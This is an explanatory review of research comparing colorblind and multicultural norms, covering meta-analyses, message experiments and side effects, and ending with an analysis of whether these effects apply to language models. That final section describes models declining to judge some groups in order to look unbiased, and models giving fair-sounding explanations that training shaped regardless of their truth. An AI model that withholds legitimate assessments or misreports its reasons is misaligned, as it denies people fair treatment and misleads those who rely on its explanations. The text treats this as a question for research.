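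Seeing other groups in a positive light is arguably part of multiculturalism, so a cheerful text may represent it fairly, but that doesn't explain why the colorblind text has to be gloomy. Becker and colleagues rewrote both texts, removing the warnings about conflict and the instructions to look past ethnicity. The new colorblind text instead included advice to value each person's individuality. People recognized each norm as well in the new versions as in the old ones, and rated the new versions almost equally positive, at 6.10 and 6.09. Becker and colleagues propose testing next how the new texts affect sorting and prejudice.

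### What the pooled studies show

Most research on the norms asks people how far they agree with a norm, without showing them a message, and correlates their answers with their measured bias. Leslie and colleagues pooled 296 results from 167 samples in 114 articles. Most of the results are correlations of this kind, and the rest come from experiments. The table gives the average correlations, adjusted away from zero to allow for imprecise questionnaires. A negative number under the three kinds of bias means that people who endorse the belief tend to show less of that bias. An asterisk marks averages that are statistically compatible with zero.

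| Belief | Prejudice | Discrimination | Stereotyping | Support for diversity policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multicultural norm | −.32 | −.22 | −.17 | .57 |
| Colorblind norm | −.07 | −.08* | −.19 | −.25 |
| Meritocracy | −.15* | −.48 | .00* | −.45 |
| Assimilation | .34 | .40 | .17 | −.38 |

People who endorse the multicultural norm show less stereotyping, prejudice and discrimination. People who endorse the colorblind norm stereotype less and are very slightly less prejudiced, though the 95 percent interval for prejudice barely excludes zero (−.15 to −.003). Whether they discriminate less is unclear, because that interval includes zero (−.24 to .08). Of the four beliefs, only assimilation is associated with more bias, which is a good reason to separate it from colorblindness in questionnaires, many of which combine the two.

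The two norms differ in which stereotypes they are linked to, though they look equally good when negative and neutral stereotypes are combined. Endorsing either norm is correlated with holding fewer negative stereotypes, more strongly for multiculturalism (−.39) than for colorblindness (−.20). For neutral stereotypes, such as the belief that Mexican Americans are family-oriented, endorsing colorblindness is correlated with holding fewer (−.23), while the correlation for multiculturalism is positive but compatible with zero (.13). This roughly matches what Wolsko and colleagues found with their texts. But the colorblind figures for stereotyping are based on nine results from 823 people, compared with 74 results from 32,497 people for the figure on multiculturalism and prejudice.

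The correlations behind these averages also vary a lot. Leslie and colleagues estimate that in 80 percent of settings the true correlation between colorblindness and prejudice is between −.28 and .13, so in some settings colorblind people are probably more prejudiced. For multiculturalism, the range is −.62 to −.02. Multiculturalism is also more strongly linked to low prejudice among majority groups (−.34) than among minorities (−.17). Some of the variation may come from the questionnaires. According to *More Similarity if Different, More Difference if Similar* (2022), some measures of multiculturalism share only about 27 percent of their variance.

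*The Relationships of Intergroup Ideologies to Ethnic Prejudice* (Whitley and Webster, 2019), a second meta-analysis, covers only majority groups and ethnic prejudice. It reports results as *g*, a difference in standard deviations like the *d* used for suppression. Multiculturalism was associated with less prejudice, with a *g* of −0.26 on explicit measures and −0.19 on implicit ones. For colorblindness, *g* was −0.07 on explicit measures. The direct comparison favored multiculturalism by 0.15. Assimilation was associated with much more prejudice (0.80).

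The two meta-analyses agree on the ranking but not on the size of the benefit. Leslie and colleagues found an average correlation of −.26 between multiculturalism and prejudice before adjustment, which corresponds to a *g* of about −0.54. That is roughly twice the effect in Whitley and Webster, whose similar-looking figure is a *g*, not a correlation. Whitley and Webster's focus on majority groups can't explain the gap, because Leslie and colleagues found a stronger link in those groups. The meta-analyses include different studies and combine them differently, and the gap is a reason not to treat either figure as precise.

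Whitley and Webster also found that experiments and correlational studies gave different results, as did studies inside and outside the United States. In experiments on multiculturalism, the results depended on whether the message was abstract or concrete. Their pooled figure of −0.26 therefore combines kinds of studies that gave different results, and shouldn't be read as the effect a multicultural message would have.

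### Why the correlations can't settle it

Only 23 percent of the studies that Leslie and colleagues pooled were experiments. The rest compared people who already held different beliefs, and such people differ in many other ways.

Suppose the hospital has 200 staff, half of whom grew up in mixed neighborhoods. On a prejudice scale from 0 to 100, the staff from mixed neighborhoods average 30 and the others average 50. Eighty of the staff from mixed neighborhoods endorse the multicultural norm, compared with 20 of the others. Within each group, endorsing the norm makes no difference to prejudice. The 100 people who endorse it then average 34, and the other 100 average 46. A survey would show a 12-point gap, even though the norm had no effect on anyone.

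In real data, politics could easily play the role that neighborhoods play here, as Singal argues in an earlier essay, *Is There “An Extensive Body Of Rigorous Research”* (2023). Liberals are more likely than conservatives to endorse multiculturalism and to give the answers that count as tolerant. Prejudice may also affect which norm people endorse, since someone who dislikes immigrants has a reason to reject a norm of valuing their culture. Leslie and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and recommend testing it.

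Sometimes the two questionnaires overlap so much that a correlation is almost guaranteed. One of the largest samples in the meta-analysis comes from a 1991 survey of Canadians. Its multiculturalism scale includes the statement that national unity suffers when people of different backgrounds keep "sticking to their old ways". Its tolerance scale includes a question about whether recent immigrants should have as much say in the country's future as people born there. Someone who resents immigrants will probably score low on both. The survey's correlation between multiculturalism and prejudice was −.56, and it supplied about a tenth of the participants in the meta-analysis's average for that correlation. Since Leslie and colleagues weight studies by size, leaving it out would move the unadjusted average from −.26 to about −.23. So the overall result doesn't depend on this survey, but other surveys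 may have the same flaw.

The figure for meritocracy and discrimination (−.48) is even harder to interpret. Singal traced part of it to a study of American military personnel, who make up about 16 percent of the people in that average. They rated whether their leaders made honest efforts to stop racial harassment, and how much harassment they had experienced themselves. Those who trusted their leaders more reported less harassment. Leslie and colleagues counted trust in leaders as a belief in meritocracy, and one of the military study's authors told Singal that Leslie and colleagues had represented her work faithfully. But the result doesn't show whether people who believe in meritocracy treat others better. Leslie and colleagues report that their conclusions stay the same when they exclude measures of discrimination that people had experienced themselves.

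Experiments can rule out such explanations because they randomly assign people to read different texts. But for many combinations of belief and outcome, Leslie and colleagues had too few experiments to pool reliably on their own. They also had to leave out experiments that, like Richeson and Nussbaum's, compared two norms without a control group.

### One paper, read both ways

In 2023 the writer Coleman Hughes gave a TED talk defending colorblindness, and some of TED's staff objected to publishing it. Adam Grant, an organizational psychologist, wrote to Chris Anderson, the head of TED, that the talk was "directly contradicted by an extensive body of rigorous research". He cited the meta-analysis by Leslie and colleagues, which he said showed that color-conscious approaches reduce prejudice and discrimination, while colorblind ones often fail and sometimes backfire.

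According to Why Evolution Is True's *Coleman Hughes's final word on TED* (2023), Hughes did not know of the meta-analysis when he wrote the talk. After reading it, he replied that it largely supported him. He quoted its findings that colorblindness is associated with less stereotyping and prejudice, and meritocracy with less discrimination.

Hughes was right that colorblindness correlates negatively with bias, and Grant was right that multiculturalism has the stronger record overall. The averages give less support to Grant's claim that colorblind approaches backfire. The belief associated with more prejudice and discrimination is assimilation, which Hughes did not defend. Leslie and colleagues do cite individual studies in which colorblindness increased prejudice, for example among people who favor a hierarchy of groups. Grant also called the paper a meta-analysis of 296 studies, but 296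 is the number of results, and many studies contributed more than one.

The averages for colorblindness include one unfavorable result, lower support for diversity policies. Leslie and colleagues treat such support as a sign of good relations between groups. But Hughes opposes race-based policies on principle, so counting lower support against him assumes that he is wrong about those policies. Singal makes a similar objection, which he credits to the psychologist Robert Guttentag, and concludes that the paper can neither support nor debunk Hughes's talk.

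The correlations behind both readings can't show that either norm improves anything. Grant treated them as effects when he wrote that color-conscious models "reduce" prejudice, while Hughes's reply used the more careful wording of the results section. Leslie and colleagues encouraged the confusion by writing throughout about the "effects" of ideologies. Grant told Singal that he would have written "relationship" himself, but that using "effects" this way was probably too common to change.

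### Hughes's case for colorblindness

Hughes defines colorblindness as the principle that people should try their best to treat others without regard to race, in their own lives and in public policy. This is more modest than the norm his critics usually attack. He accepts that everyone sees race and that race can affect how people treat one another. He compares "colorblind" to "warmhearted", which also uses a physical metaphor for something that isn't physical. He wants supporters to stop saying "I don't see color", because it is false and invites misunderstanding.

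Hughes also argues that the principle is compatible with fighting injustice. Programs based on income, such as need-based financial aid, identify the people who need help more accurately than programs based on race, and they are more popular. Singal adds that they will often help minorities disproportionately, because members of many minority groups are more likely to be poor. A policy can also remove discretion from officials who might be biased. Hughes's example is a speed camera, which can't treat a Black driver differently from a White one. Singal points out that officials could still put more cameras in Black neighborhoods, so somebody has to check the results by race.

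This version of the norm avoids several standard objections. A manager who follows it can notice that Rosa Hernández is Mexican American and think about it freely, as long as it doesn't affect whom she hires. She doesn't have to suppress the thought, so it won't rebound. She can also admire Hernández's culture, so the norm is compatible with part of multiculturalism. The two norms conflict only when the manager has to decide whether knowing the neighborhood's patients counts in Hernández's favor, and even then she could give the same credit to anyone who knows them, whatever their ethnicity.

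The principle's main weakness is that people may not manage to follow it. In the weapon task, students who were told to ignore race and sincerely tried to were no less biased than students who weren't told to. Hughes's speed camera avoids this problem because no person has to try to ignore race, but a manager reading applications has no such help unless the hospital provides it.

The message experiments hardly test Hughes's version of colorblindness, which is a principle about how to treat people. Wolsko's colorblind text is about how to view people, and most of the outcomes in these experiments are feelings and beliefs. Testing Hughes's principle would require experiments in which people read a message in which noticing race is treated as inevitable, and then make decisions about others.

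### How much weight the experiments can bear

If correlations can't show cause, the evidence has to come from experiments, and Singal doubts that these are good enough. He thinks reading a paragraph and then rating groups on a feeling thermometer is so unlike real life that the results can't show which approach would help a divided society. He also expects that many of the results won't replicate, and cites a large project in which only 14 of 55 social psychology findings did.

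Grant replied that critics of psychology often act like prosecutors, dismissing a whole literature because of its weakest studies instead of looking for patterns across the strongest ones. He cited as strong evidence an experiment by Apfelbaum and colleagues on 60 children aged eight to eleven. The children heard a story promoting either colorblindness or the value of racial differences, and then a description of a boy who tripped a Black classmate and gave a racist reason for it. Half the children in the colorblind group recognized this as racial discrimination, compared with 77 percent in the other group. The gap is large enough to take seriously, but no children heard a neutral story, and recognizing discrimination is different from being free of prejudice. Singal suggests that the children may simply have applied the story's advice for the rest of the session.

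Grant also agreed that psychologists should be cautious about generalizing from artificial experiments, and that field studies and measures of behavior matter most, which puts him closer to Singal than their exchange suggests. Such evidence is scarce throughout research on reducing prejudice. Paluck, Porat and colleagues (2020) reviewed 418 experiments and classified 76 percent as "light touch" interventions, whose long-term effects are unclear.

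Sample size is a more basic problem. Whitley and Webster estimate the gap between the two norms at 0.15 standard deviations, and an experiment needs about 700 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap that small. Wolsko and colleagues had about 40 per group in their first experiment, which gives the same chance of detecting a gap of 0.63 standard deviations. Correll and colleagues had about 20 per group in theirs.

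## What side effects does each norm have?

A norm can reduce prejudice and still lead people to misjudge a situation or treat someone as a representative of her group. Leslie and colleagues found that people who endorse the multicultural norm are less prejudiced on average, but averages like this don't capture such effects. Most research on the side effects of colorblindness is about people who avoid mentioning race or fail to notice that it matters. Research on the side effects of multiculturalism is mostly about what people come to expect of minorities after reading that group differences are valuable.

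### Avoiding any mention of race

Strategic colorblindness means avoiding any mention of race so as not to appear prejudiced. Psychologists study it with a photo-identification game in which mentioning race is useful and harmless. *The impact of social norms on navigating race* (Meyers, Williams and colleagues, 2021) uses a version in which a player looks at 30 photographs of faces and tries to work out which one the experimenter has picked, asking as few yes-or-no questions as possible. About half the faces are Black and half White, about half are women, and about half have a red background and the rest a blue one. Asking about all three features leaves about four photographs. Asking only about gender and background leaves seven or eight, so a player who avoids race needs roughly one extra question per round.

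Norton, Sommers and colleagues (2006), in *Color blindness and interracial interaction*, found that White people are good at sorting faces by race but understate how good they are. They then had White participants play a face-identification game with a Black or a White partner. Players with a Black partner were less likely to mention race, and they communicated and performed worse as a result. Players who avoided mentioning race also made less eye contact with Black partners and seemed less friendly to them.

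That last result is a correlation. A player might both avoid the word "Black" and look away because she is nervous about seeming racist, in which case talking openly about race wouldn't make her any friendlier. The effect of the partner's race on what players said is better evidence, because the experimenters decided who played with whom.

Norton, Sommers and Apfelbaum (2008), in *Seeing Race and Seeming Racist?*, ran four further experiments with a two-person game. White players' willingness to mention race depended heavily on the apparent norm, and those most concerned about appearing biased were the most likely to avoid it. Avoiding race is meant to reassure Black observers, but when race was plainly relevant to the game, they thought White players who avoided it were more prejudiced than those who mentioned it. White observers judged the players differently. When race was less relevant,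 Black and White observers largely agreed. So silence about race seems to do the most damage when race is obviously useful.

These early experiments were small. Meyers and colleagues aimed for 30 participants from each racial group in one of their studies because earlier research had used similar numbers. They ran the game in Hawai‘i, where no racial group is a majority. In their first study, 77 of 91 Asian students mentioned race at least once. In the second, 32 of 34 Asian players and 26 of 32 White players did.

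This doesn't contradict the 2006 result, in which White players avoided mentioning race when their partner was Black. In both later studies the experimenter was the same race as the player, so no White player had a Black partner. The second study was also too small to detect anything less than a fairly large difference between Asian and White players.

The third study is more informative because Meyers and colleagues changed the norm and observed the effects. They randomly assigned 112 Asian students to three groups. One group played the game right after reading the instructions. The other two first watched a video of a supposed earlier player who never asked about race. In one video, the player said that people in Hawai‘i don't use race "because it's racist". In the other, the player wasn't sure why they don't.

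| What students saw before playing | Never mentioned race | Rounds in which they mentioned race |
|---|---|---|
| No video | 3% | 76% |
| A player who avoids race without a reason | 49% | 36% |
| A player who avoids race and calls mentioning it racist | 68% | 14% |

Watching one stranger avoid mentioning race led about half the students to avoid it too, and the accusation of racism made mentions of race even rarer. When the experimenters asked students in the last group to explain themselves, only 27 percent gave a social reason. Nearly half talked about what they could or couldn't see, and some said they couldn't really tell someone's race by looking. Meyers and colleagues suspect that students came up with these reasons to justify their silence. That seems likely, since almost everyone who hadn't seen a video used race without difficulty. People's own explanations may therefore not reliably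 show whether they are following a norm of silence.

In a fourth study, Meyers and colleagues surveyed 306 Asian and White adults in Hawai‘i, California and Massachusetts. People in more diverse places endorsed colorblindness less, by about one point on a six-point scale for every 50 points on a 100-point index of local diversity. People who thought that talking about race was prejudiced endorsed colorblindness more. Because people partly choose where they live, the survey can't show that diversity changes the norm. But it suggests that results from mostly White Massachusetts, where Norton and colleagues ran their experiments, may not hold everywhere.

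### Failing to recognize discrimination

People who learn to look past race may fail to notice discrimination. The main evidence is the experiment on 60 children that Adam Grant cited against Coleman Hughes. In one of the stories the children heard, a White boy left a Black classmate out of his birthday party. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *In Blind Pursuit of Racial Equality?*, 43 percent of the children who had heard the lesson on valuing differences saw discrimination in this story, compared with 10 percent of those who had heard the colorblind lesson.

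Nobody can say which group judged the party correctly, because children leave classmates out for many reasons. The story of the attack is a fairer test because the racist motive was explicit. If the two groups were the same size, the gap on that story was about eight children.

The researchers also filmed the children retelling the stories and showed the recordings to two experienced teachers, who didn't know the purpose of the study. The teachers saw less need to intervene when the child had heard the colorblind lesson. A school that taught colorblindness and then counted reports of racist bullying might therefore see the number fall even if the bullying continued.

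The Association for Psychological Science's *Colorblind?* partly makes up for the lack of a control group by noting that children with no training in race relations recognize discrimination about as often as those who learned to value differences. This suggests that the colorblind lesson made children less likely to recognize discrimination. But that comparison isn't randomized, and the finding comes from a single sample of children in a well-to-do Boston suburb.

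Research on mock juries suggests a related problem in adults. In studies published in 2000 and 2001, Sommers and Ellsworth varied whether a trial drew attention to race. White participants judged Black and White defendants about equally when it did, but judged the Black defendant more harshly when it didn't, even though they still knew his race. Sommers and Ellsworth argue that reminding White jurors of race makes them guard more against prejudice.

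This seems to conflict with the weapon task, where hearing about race increased its effect on people's guesses. Time may explain the difference, since students in the weapon task had less than a second to respond, while a juror has time to notice a biased reaction and correct it. Nobody told these jurors to be colorblind, so the studies don't measure the effects of that norm, but they do cast doubt on the idea that leaving race unmentioned keeps it out of a decision.

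Cohn, Bucolo and colleagues (2009) found a compatible result in *Reducing White Juror Bias*. White participants' racist beliefs were related to their verdicts only when the trial didn't draw attention to the defendant's race. Sommers was one of the researchers, so this isn't an independent replication. Showing that bias appears in one version of a trial but not another also requires more participants than showing that bias exists at all.

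### Preferring people who fit the stereotype

Teaching people to value group differences may lead them to prefer minority members who differ from the majority in the expected ways. Gutiérrez and Unzueta (2010) tested this by having people read a multicultural or colorblind message and then judge a member of a minority. After the multicultural message, people liked him more if he had stereotypical tastes, such as basketball and hip-hop, than if he preferred surfing and country dancing. After the colorblind message, they tended to prefer the person who didn't fit the stereotype.

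Two equally qualified Mexican American applicants could therefore fare differently at the hospital. A manager who has accepted the multicultural message may like Rosa Hernández, who ran a Latino student association, more than the other applicant, who ran the chess club. A colorblind manager may prefer the chess club applicant. These preferences could cancel out in an average of how warmly people feel toward Mexican Americans. The evidence comes from two laboratory experiments on how much people liked someone described to them, so it doesn't show how much the preference matters in hiring.

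Members of minorities seem to expect this kind of judgment. *Person-Message Fit* (Kirby and Kaiser, 2020) describes five experiments in which a total of 1,316 African Americans read a consulting company's recruitment brochure and then imagined an interview there. In the first experiment, the colorblind brochure urged employees to embrace their similarities and called race, ethnicity and culture immaterial. The multicultural brochure urged them to embrace their differences and called race, ethnicity and culture an asset. A third brochure didn't mention the company's approach to diversity. The colorblind and multicultural versions differed in only 7 percent of their words, so differences in tone are less of a problem here than with the texts by Wolsko and colleagues.

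People who read the multicultural brochure expected more pressure to behave like a typical member of their group than people who read either of the other brochures. Their reaction to this depended on how central being Black was to their identity. If it was central, they expected to feel less anxious and more like themselves at the multicultural company than at the other two. If it wasn't, they expected to feel more anxious and less like themselves at the multicultural company than at the colorblind one.

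The second group didn't reliably expect to feel worse at the multicultural company than at the one with the neutral brochure, so the colorblind brochure may have put them at ease, rather than the multicultural one making them uneasy. But when participants in the last experiment described themselves as if applying for a job, this group came across as less authentic at the multicultural company than at either of the others, which was associated with worse hiring prospects. Kirby and Kaiser had also predicted that this group would start describing themselves in stereotypical terms, but found no sign of it.

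The total sample is large for this field, and Kirby and Kaiser reported every experiment they ran on the question. The finding about pressure is less secure, because they measured pressure only in the first experiment, which 256 people completed. About a third of those who started that experiment dropped out.

Gündemir and colleagues describe other unwanted effects of multicultural messages. Minorities may feel singled out, or feel that being valued for their ethnicity makes them less American. White employees often feel left out, and may then support diversity programs less. Some researchers have proposed an "all-inclusive" version that explicitly counts the majority among the groups whose culture is worth valuing.

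### Believing that race is fixed by biology

Race essentialism is the belief that racial differences are biological and can't change. It is separate from prejudice, since a person can think every group has a fixed nature and admire them all. A norm that treats racial differences as important and valuable might also suggest that they are deep and permanent.

Wilton, Apfelbaum and Good (2019) tested this in two experiments. In the first, which Pacific Standard's *Research Suggests Exposure to Multiculturalism Prompts People to Inflate the Importance of Race* describes, 165 students at Rutgers University read a multicultural excerpt, a colorblind one or one unrelated to race, which they thought came from the university's strategic plan. They then rated 22 statements about race, such as that siblings with the same parents will always be of the same race. Students who had read the multicultural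 excerpt agreed more with essentialist statements than those who had read the colorblind one, but didn't differ clearly from those whose excerpt was unrelated to race.

In the second experiment, 150 people recruited online again showed more essentialism after the multicultural text than after the colorblind one, and this time also more than the control group. Only this experiment gives reason to think that the multicultural text increased essentialism, since in the first the colorblind text may have reduced it. Each experiment had only about 50 people per condition, and both used versions of Wolsko and colleagues' two texts, which differ in tone. Some of the 22 statements also concern physical features and family resemblance. A person could agree with those without believing that groups have fixed characters, the belief that would worry most critics of multiculturalism.

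Essentialism matters mainly if it leads to worse treatment, and it is uncertain whether it does. In surveys, people who hold essentialist beliefs tend to be more prejudiced. But in experiments described in an abstract reposted by the blog Ethical Psychology (2021), researchers changed people's belief in biological essentialism and found no evidence that this caused stereotyping or prejudice, although they had expected it would. They conclude that any causal effect is weaker or more complicated than psychologists often assume.

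In the second experiment by Wilton and her colleagues, people who had read the multicultural text were also less inclined than those who had read the colorblind one to see racial inequality in the United States as a problem. This may matter more in practice than the previous result. In research that Gündemir and colleagues review, members of minorities took a company's multicultural mission statement as a sign that it treated minorities fairly. They then gave less weight to information about possible discrimination there, and found complaints about it less legitimate. Both norms therefore carry a risk that people will overlook discrimination, because a colorblind lesson may keep them from connecting an incident with race and a multicultural statement may persuade them that the organization wouldn't discriminate.

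### Race and gender

Gündemir and colleagues conclude that awareness of differences tends to suit racial minorities at work, while gender-blindness tends to suit women. Minority employees feel more included and engaged, and perceive less bias, in organizations that value differences. Women in gender-blind settings report more confidence, particularly where men are the majority, and this confidence leads them to take more risks. In one experiment, men prompted to think in a gender-blind way before a conversation became less dominant, and the women talked more.

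The review's explanation is that awareness of race and awareness of gender draw attention to different things. A multicultural message about race usually concerns cultures and experiences that the majority has overlooked. A message about gender differences tends to bring to mind the stereotype that women are warm and men are assertive, and people associate assertiveness with leadership. If the hospital praised what women bring to management, staff might think of kindness rather than competence.

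If that is right, the contrast depends on which differences a message emphasizes, and only indirectly on whether the group is defined by race or sex. Some evidence supports this. A message describing women's experiences, including the obstacles they face, made men better at recognizing discrimination and more supportive of affirmative action than a general message about gender awareness did. By the same reasoning, a message about race that brought abilities to mind could harm minorities. A manager who values Hernández's knowledge of a neighborhood is less likely to cause harm than one who values her supposed warmth.

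In the study that links White employees' beliefs to minorities' engagement at work, the measure of colorblindness actually measured beliefs about assimilation. In another study, minority participants had more confidence in their ability to lead, and more ambition to do so, after reading a multicultural mission statement than after reading a colorblind one that stressed what everyone has in common. But a different colorblind statement, which stressed that every individual is different, worked about as well as the multicultural one. Much of the apparent advantage of multiculturalism for minorities may therefore come from comparing it with versions of colorblindness that encourage blending in.

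Preferences also vary with group size. White students at predominantly Black colleges want their college to recognize group differences, but they prefer assimilation for the country as a whole, where they are the majority. This suggests that people want recognition where their group is small or has less power. But other research in the review found that when a minority makes up only about 5 percent of a company, its members may prefer to blend in, and that women prefer an emphasis on difference once they make up about 40 percent. These results are hard to reconcile with a simple rule that smaller groups want more recognition. Women's preferences also vary with their priorities: those who put their careers first prefer gender-blindness, while those who put family first prefer awareness.

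Gündemir and colleagues describe the research on women as new and limited. Much of it comes from Martin, one of the review's three authors, and her collaborators, so independent replications would be especially useful.

Gender-blindness can make people harsher toward women who behave in a traditionally feminine way. In experiments by Castilla and Benard, decision makers gave men larger bonuses than equally qualified women when the company said that it rewarded merit. Working for a meritocratic company may have reassured them that they were fair and led them to check their own judgments less. The review counts this as a harmful side effect of gender-blindness, although a company can promise to reward merit without asking anyone to ignore gender.

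Gündemir and other colleagues have tested multicultural meritocracy as a way to limit the side effects. In this approach, a company says it values both diversity and high qualifications. This message activated fewer stereotypes of minorities than a purely multicultural one and made the majority feel less excluded, while minorities stayed just as engaged. Researchers had not tested an equivalent for gender when the review appeared.

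### Messages that put people under pressure

Any norm may have further side effects if people feel forced to accept it. *Ironic Effects of Antiprejudice Messages* (Legault, Gutsell and Inzlicht, 2011) compared two ways of asking people to be less prejudiced. A controlling message emphasized that society requires people to control their prejudice, while an autonomy-supporting message encouraged them to find their own reasons for doing so. People who received the controlling message showed more prejudice than people who received no message, on both explicit and implicit measures, and people who received the autonomy-supporting message showed less.

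The result fits the distinction Monteith and colleagues draw between people who personally reject stereotyping and people who mainly fear disapproval. A controlling message gives people only the fear of disapproval as a motive, and they may also resent the pressure. But the finding comes from two modestly sized experiments, neither of which measured how people felt or behaved weeks later. Someone annoyed by a controlling brochure may give the researchers hostile answers and forget it by the next day. An employer could conclude that strict rules make its staff more prejudiced only if large replications showed that the increase in prejudice is real and lasts.

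Neither message was specifically colorblind or multicultural, and an organization could present either norm by giving orders or by giving reasons. The hospital could forbid managers to mention ethnicity when they discuss applicants, or explain why judging each person's record leads to better hires. It could order staff to celebrate their colleagues' cultures, or give them reasons to be curious about those cultures. The video in which a player called mentioning race racist presented a colorblind norm in a controlling way. It stopped most students from mentioning race, but Meyers and colleagues didn't measure whether it changed the students' feelings about Black people.

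## What would have to be true of a model for these findings to apply to it?

Psychologists attribute rebound to a mental process that watches for the unwanted thought, silence about race to fear of looking prejudiced, and backlash to resentment of pressure. A language model has no reputation to protect and, as far as anyone knows, no resentment. It will show one of these effects only if something in it plays the same role as the human cause, or if it has learned the effect from text that people wrote.

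### Rebound

According to ironic process theory, checking for an unwanted thought keeps it accessible. For the theory to apply to a model, the model would need a process that keeps an unwanted concept active in order to steer the output away from it.

An instruction in the prompt can keep a concept available to a model without any monitor. If the hospital manager tells a model not to consider ethnicity, the word "ethnicity" becomes part of the text from which the model predicts every later token in the conversation. This resembles the weapon task, where merely hearing about race increased its effect on students' guesses. The model might bring up ethnicity more often while the ban applies, which would be immediate enhancement. Rebound would mean that after the manager lifts the ban, the model brings up ethnicity more than it would have without one. To show rebound, researchers need a comparison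 conversation that mentions ethnicity equally often but doesn't ban it, because mentioning a topic can itself make it more likely to return.

Feedback training changes the model's numerical weights and leaves no instruction in the prompt. This could produce silence about race in two ways. The model might still represent race internally while avoiding it in its answers, which would roughly correspond to a monitor. Or training might weaken the representation itself, leaving nothing to rebound. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) found signs of a weakened representation in Meta's Llama 3 models when a prompt left it unclear whether "black" and "white" meant races or colors.

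Two features of human rebound have no obvious counterpart in language models. First, suppression fails under mental load because people have limited attention, whereas a model does about the same amount of computation per token however many tasks the prompt contains. A crowded prompt, or a limit on how much reasoning the model writes before it answers, might have a similar effect, but that needs testing. Second, human rebound carries over from one application to the next because the same manager reads both. A model that starts a new conversation for each application carries nothing over unless the product stores memories of earlier chats.

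### Silence about race

Strategic silence has a much clearer counterpart in models. People avoid mentioning race because they fear disapproval, and a model will avoid mentioning it if training rewards answers that look unbiased. Training on raters' feedback can easily reward such answers, because a rater can see whether an answer mentions Rosa Hernández's ethnicity but not whether the same application would have scored higher under the name Rose Miller.

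Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, point out that a model can obey a rule against using race either by leaving race out of its judgment while still weighing what the person says, or by declining to judge the person at all. They argue that declining is simpler to learn and safer, because an answer with no judgment can't judge one group worse than another.

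Suppose the manager asks the model how far to trust Hernández's account of her last job. The model replies that her ethnicity plays no part in its assessment and gives her account no weight. The reply sounds impartial, but it denies her the benefit of a good record. Arnold and colleagues call this a machine analog of strategic colorblindness. They found that leading models declined to judge some racial groups far more often than others.

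A model trained not to mention race could also avoid it in tasks that are about race. Some children overlooked discrimination after a colorblind lesson. For a model to do the same, training on how to phrase answers would have to change how it classifies events. That is plausible, since training Claude on even quite narrow behavior often has broad effects, according to Askell and Carlsmith.

A model's explanation for not mentioning race deserves as much suspicion as the claim by the students in Hawai‘i that they couldn't really tell someone's race by looking. Training shapes the explanation as well as the answer, and explanations that sound fair tend to score well whether or not they are true.

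### Safeguards that depend on noticing race

White mock jurors apparently guarded against prejudice only when the trial drew attention to race. A model would show the same pattern if it had a safeguard against bias that activated only when the model represented race internally.

Feedback training could well create such a safeguard. Raters spot bias most easily when a question or an answer names a race, so most examples used to correct bias will probably name one too. Sun and colleagues suggest, as an explanation for their own results, that when a model treats "black" as a color, nothing triggers the safeguard, but the associations the model learned from human writing still influence its answer. A safeguard might also depend on particular words. Arnold and colleagues found that models gave race as a reason for declining to judge a person described as "Black" but not one described with the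 Spanish word *negro*.

If training on the colorblind norm teaches a model to represent race less, it may also switch off the safeguard that depends on representing race. Researchers can test this prediction more directly in models than in jurors, because they can increase the activity that encodes race inside a model and see whether its answers become less biased.

The results of the weapon task suggest the opposite, perhaps because the students, unlike the jurors, had no time to correct themselves. A model that writes out its reasoning before it answers might behave more like the jurors, and one that must answer in a single word might behave more like the students. But if the model has no safeguard, naming a race will make it more likely to produce the stereotypes associated with that race, however long it reasons.

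### Essentialism and backlash

If a multicultural message makes people more essentialist, they may be inferring that differences worth celebrating must be fundamental. A model could produce something similar without that inference if its training text ties traits to groups. For example, if writers often mention family when writing about Mexican Americans, a prompt that stresses Hernández's ethnicity will make words about family more likely.

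Any model trained on a large body of human writing meets this condition. But it learns an association, which is weaker than essentialism. It could describe Mexican Americans as family-oriented and still correctly explain that races are not biologically distinct kinds. Researchers should therefore test its descriptions of people separately from its answers to questions about what race is.

A multicultural guideline could also lead a model to prefer applicants who fit stereotypes of their group, as people did after a multicultural message. If raters reward answers that recognize an applicant's culture, the model has more to mention for an applicant who ran a Latino student association than for one who ran the chess club. Training on these ratings could teach the model to favor the first applicant, even if nobody intended it.

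Backlash against controlling messages is the effect least likely to transfer to models. Feedback training makes some answers more probable and others less, which doesn't obviously create resentment. So by default, an order and an explanation meant to produce the same behavior should work about equally well if they are equally clear.

Askell and Carlsmith have a different reason for preferring explanations. They imagine training Claude always to recommend professional help when someone discusses emotions, even when this doesn't serve the person. Claude might then generalize that it cares more about covering itself than about the people it talks to. A model trained under a strict ban on mentioning ethnicity could learn the same thing and might become evasive about other subjects. That would look like backlash, since a rule against bias would have led to worse treatment, but the cause would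 be generalization. Askell and Carlsmith present their reason as Anthropic's current understanding and cite no experiment on norms about race.

The table sets out what each explanation predicts.

| Effect in people | Cause in people | What a model would need | Prediction if it has this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebound | A monitor keeps the thought accessible | A process that keeps the concept active in order to avoid it | After a ban ends, more mentions of race than after a neutral conversation about it |
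| Strategic silence | Fear of looking prejudiced | Reward for looking unbiased | Mentions of race fall much more than unequal treatment does |
| Harsher verdicts when race isn't salient | No reminder to guard against prejudice | A safeguard that works only when the model represents race | More bias when a prompt implies race than when it names it |
| Essentialism | Valued differences seem deep and fixed | Training text that ties traits to groups | Stressing a group brings out more stereotypes, including flattering ones |
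| Backlash | Resentment of pressure | Something that opposes pressure | Orders increase bias and explanations reduce it |

Today's models clearly meet the condition for essentialism, at least in its weaker form, and very probably meet the condition for strategic silence. Whether they have the safeguard depends on which examples their developers trained them on. Rebound and backlash require something that no developer tries to build, so the claim that they apply to models needs the strongest evidence.

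### Copying people

A model could also reproduce these effects without any of the causes in the table. Its training text includes novels, memoirs and online arguments in which people dodge the subject of race or resent a lecture about prejudice. A model that has learned to continue such texts may write a resentful reply to a bossy prompt because that is what usually comes next in them. Askell and Carlsmith similarly expect Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default because of the role of human text in its training.

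A model's training text probably includes the psychology papers. If researchers ask the model to play a participant in the white bear experiment, it may reproduce the published result. A successful replication with the original materials is therefore weak evidence that the finding applies to the model, and researchers need tasks whose results the model can't have read about.

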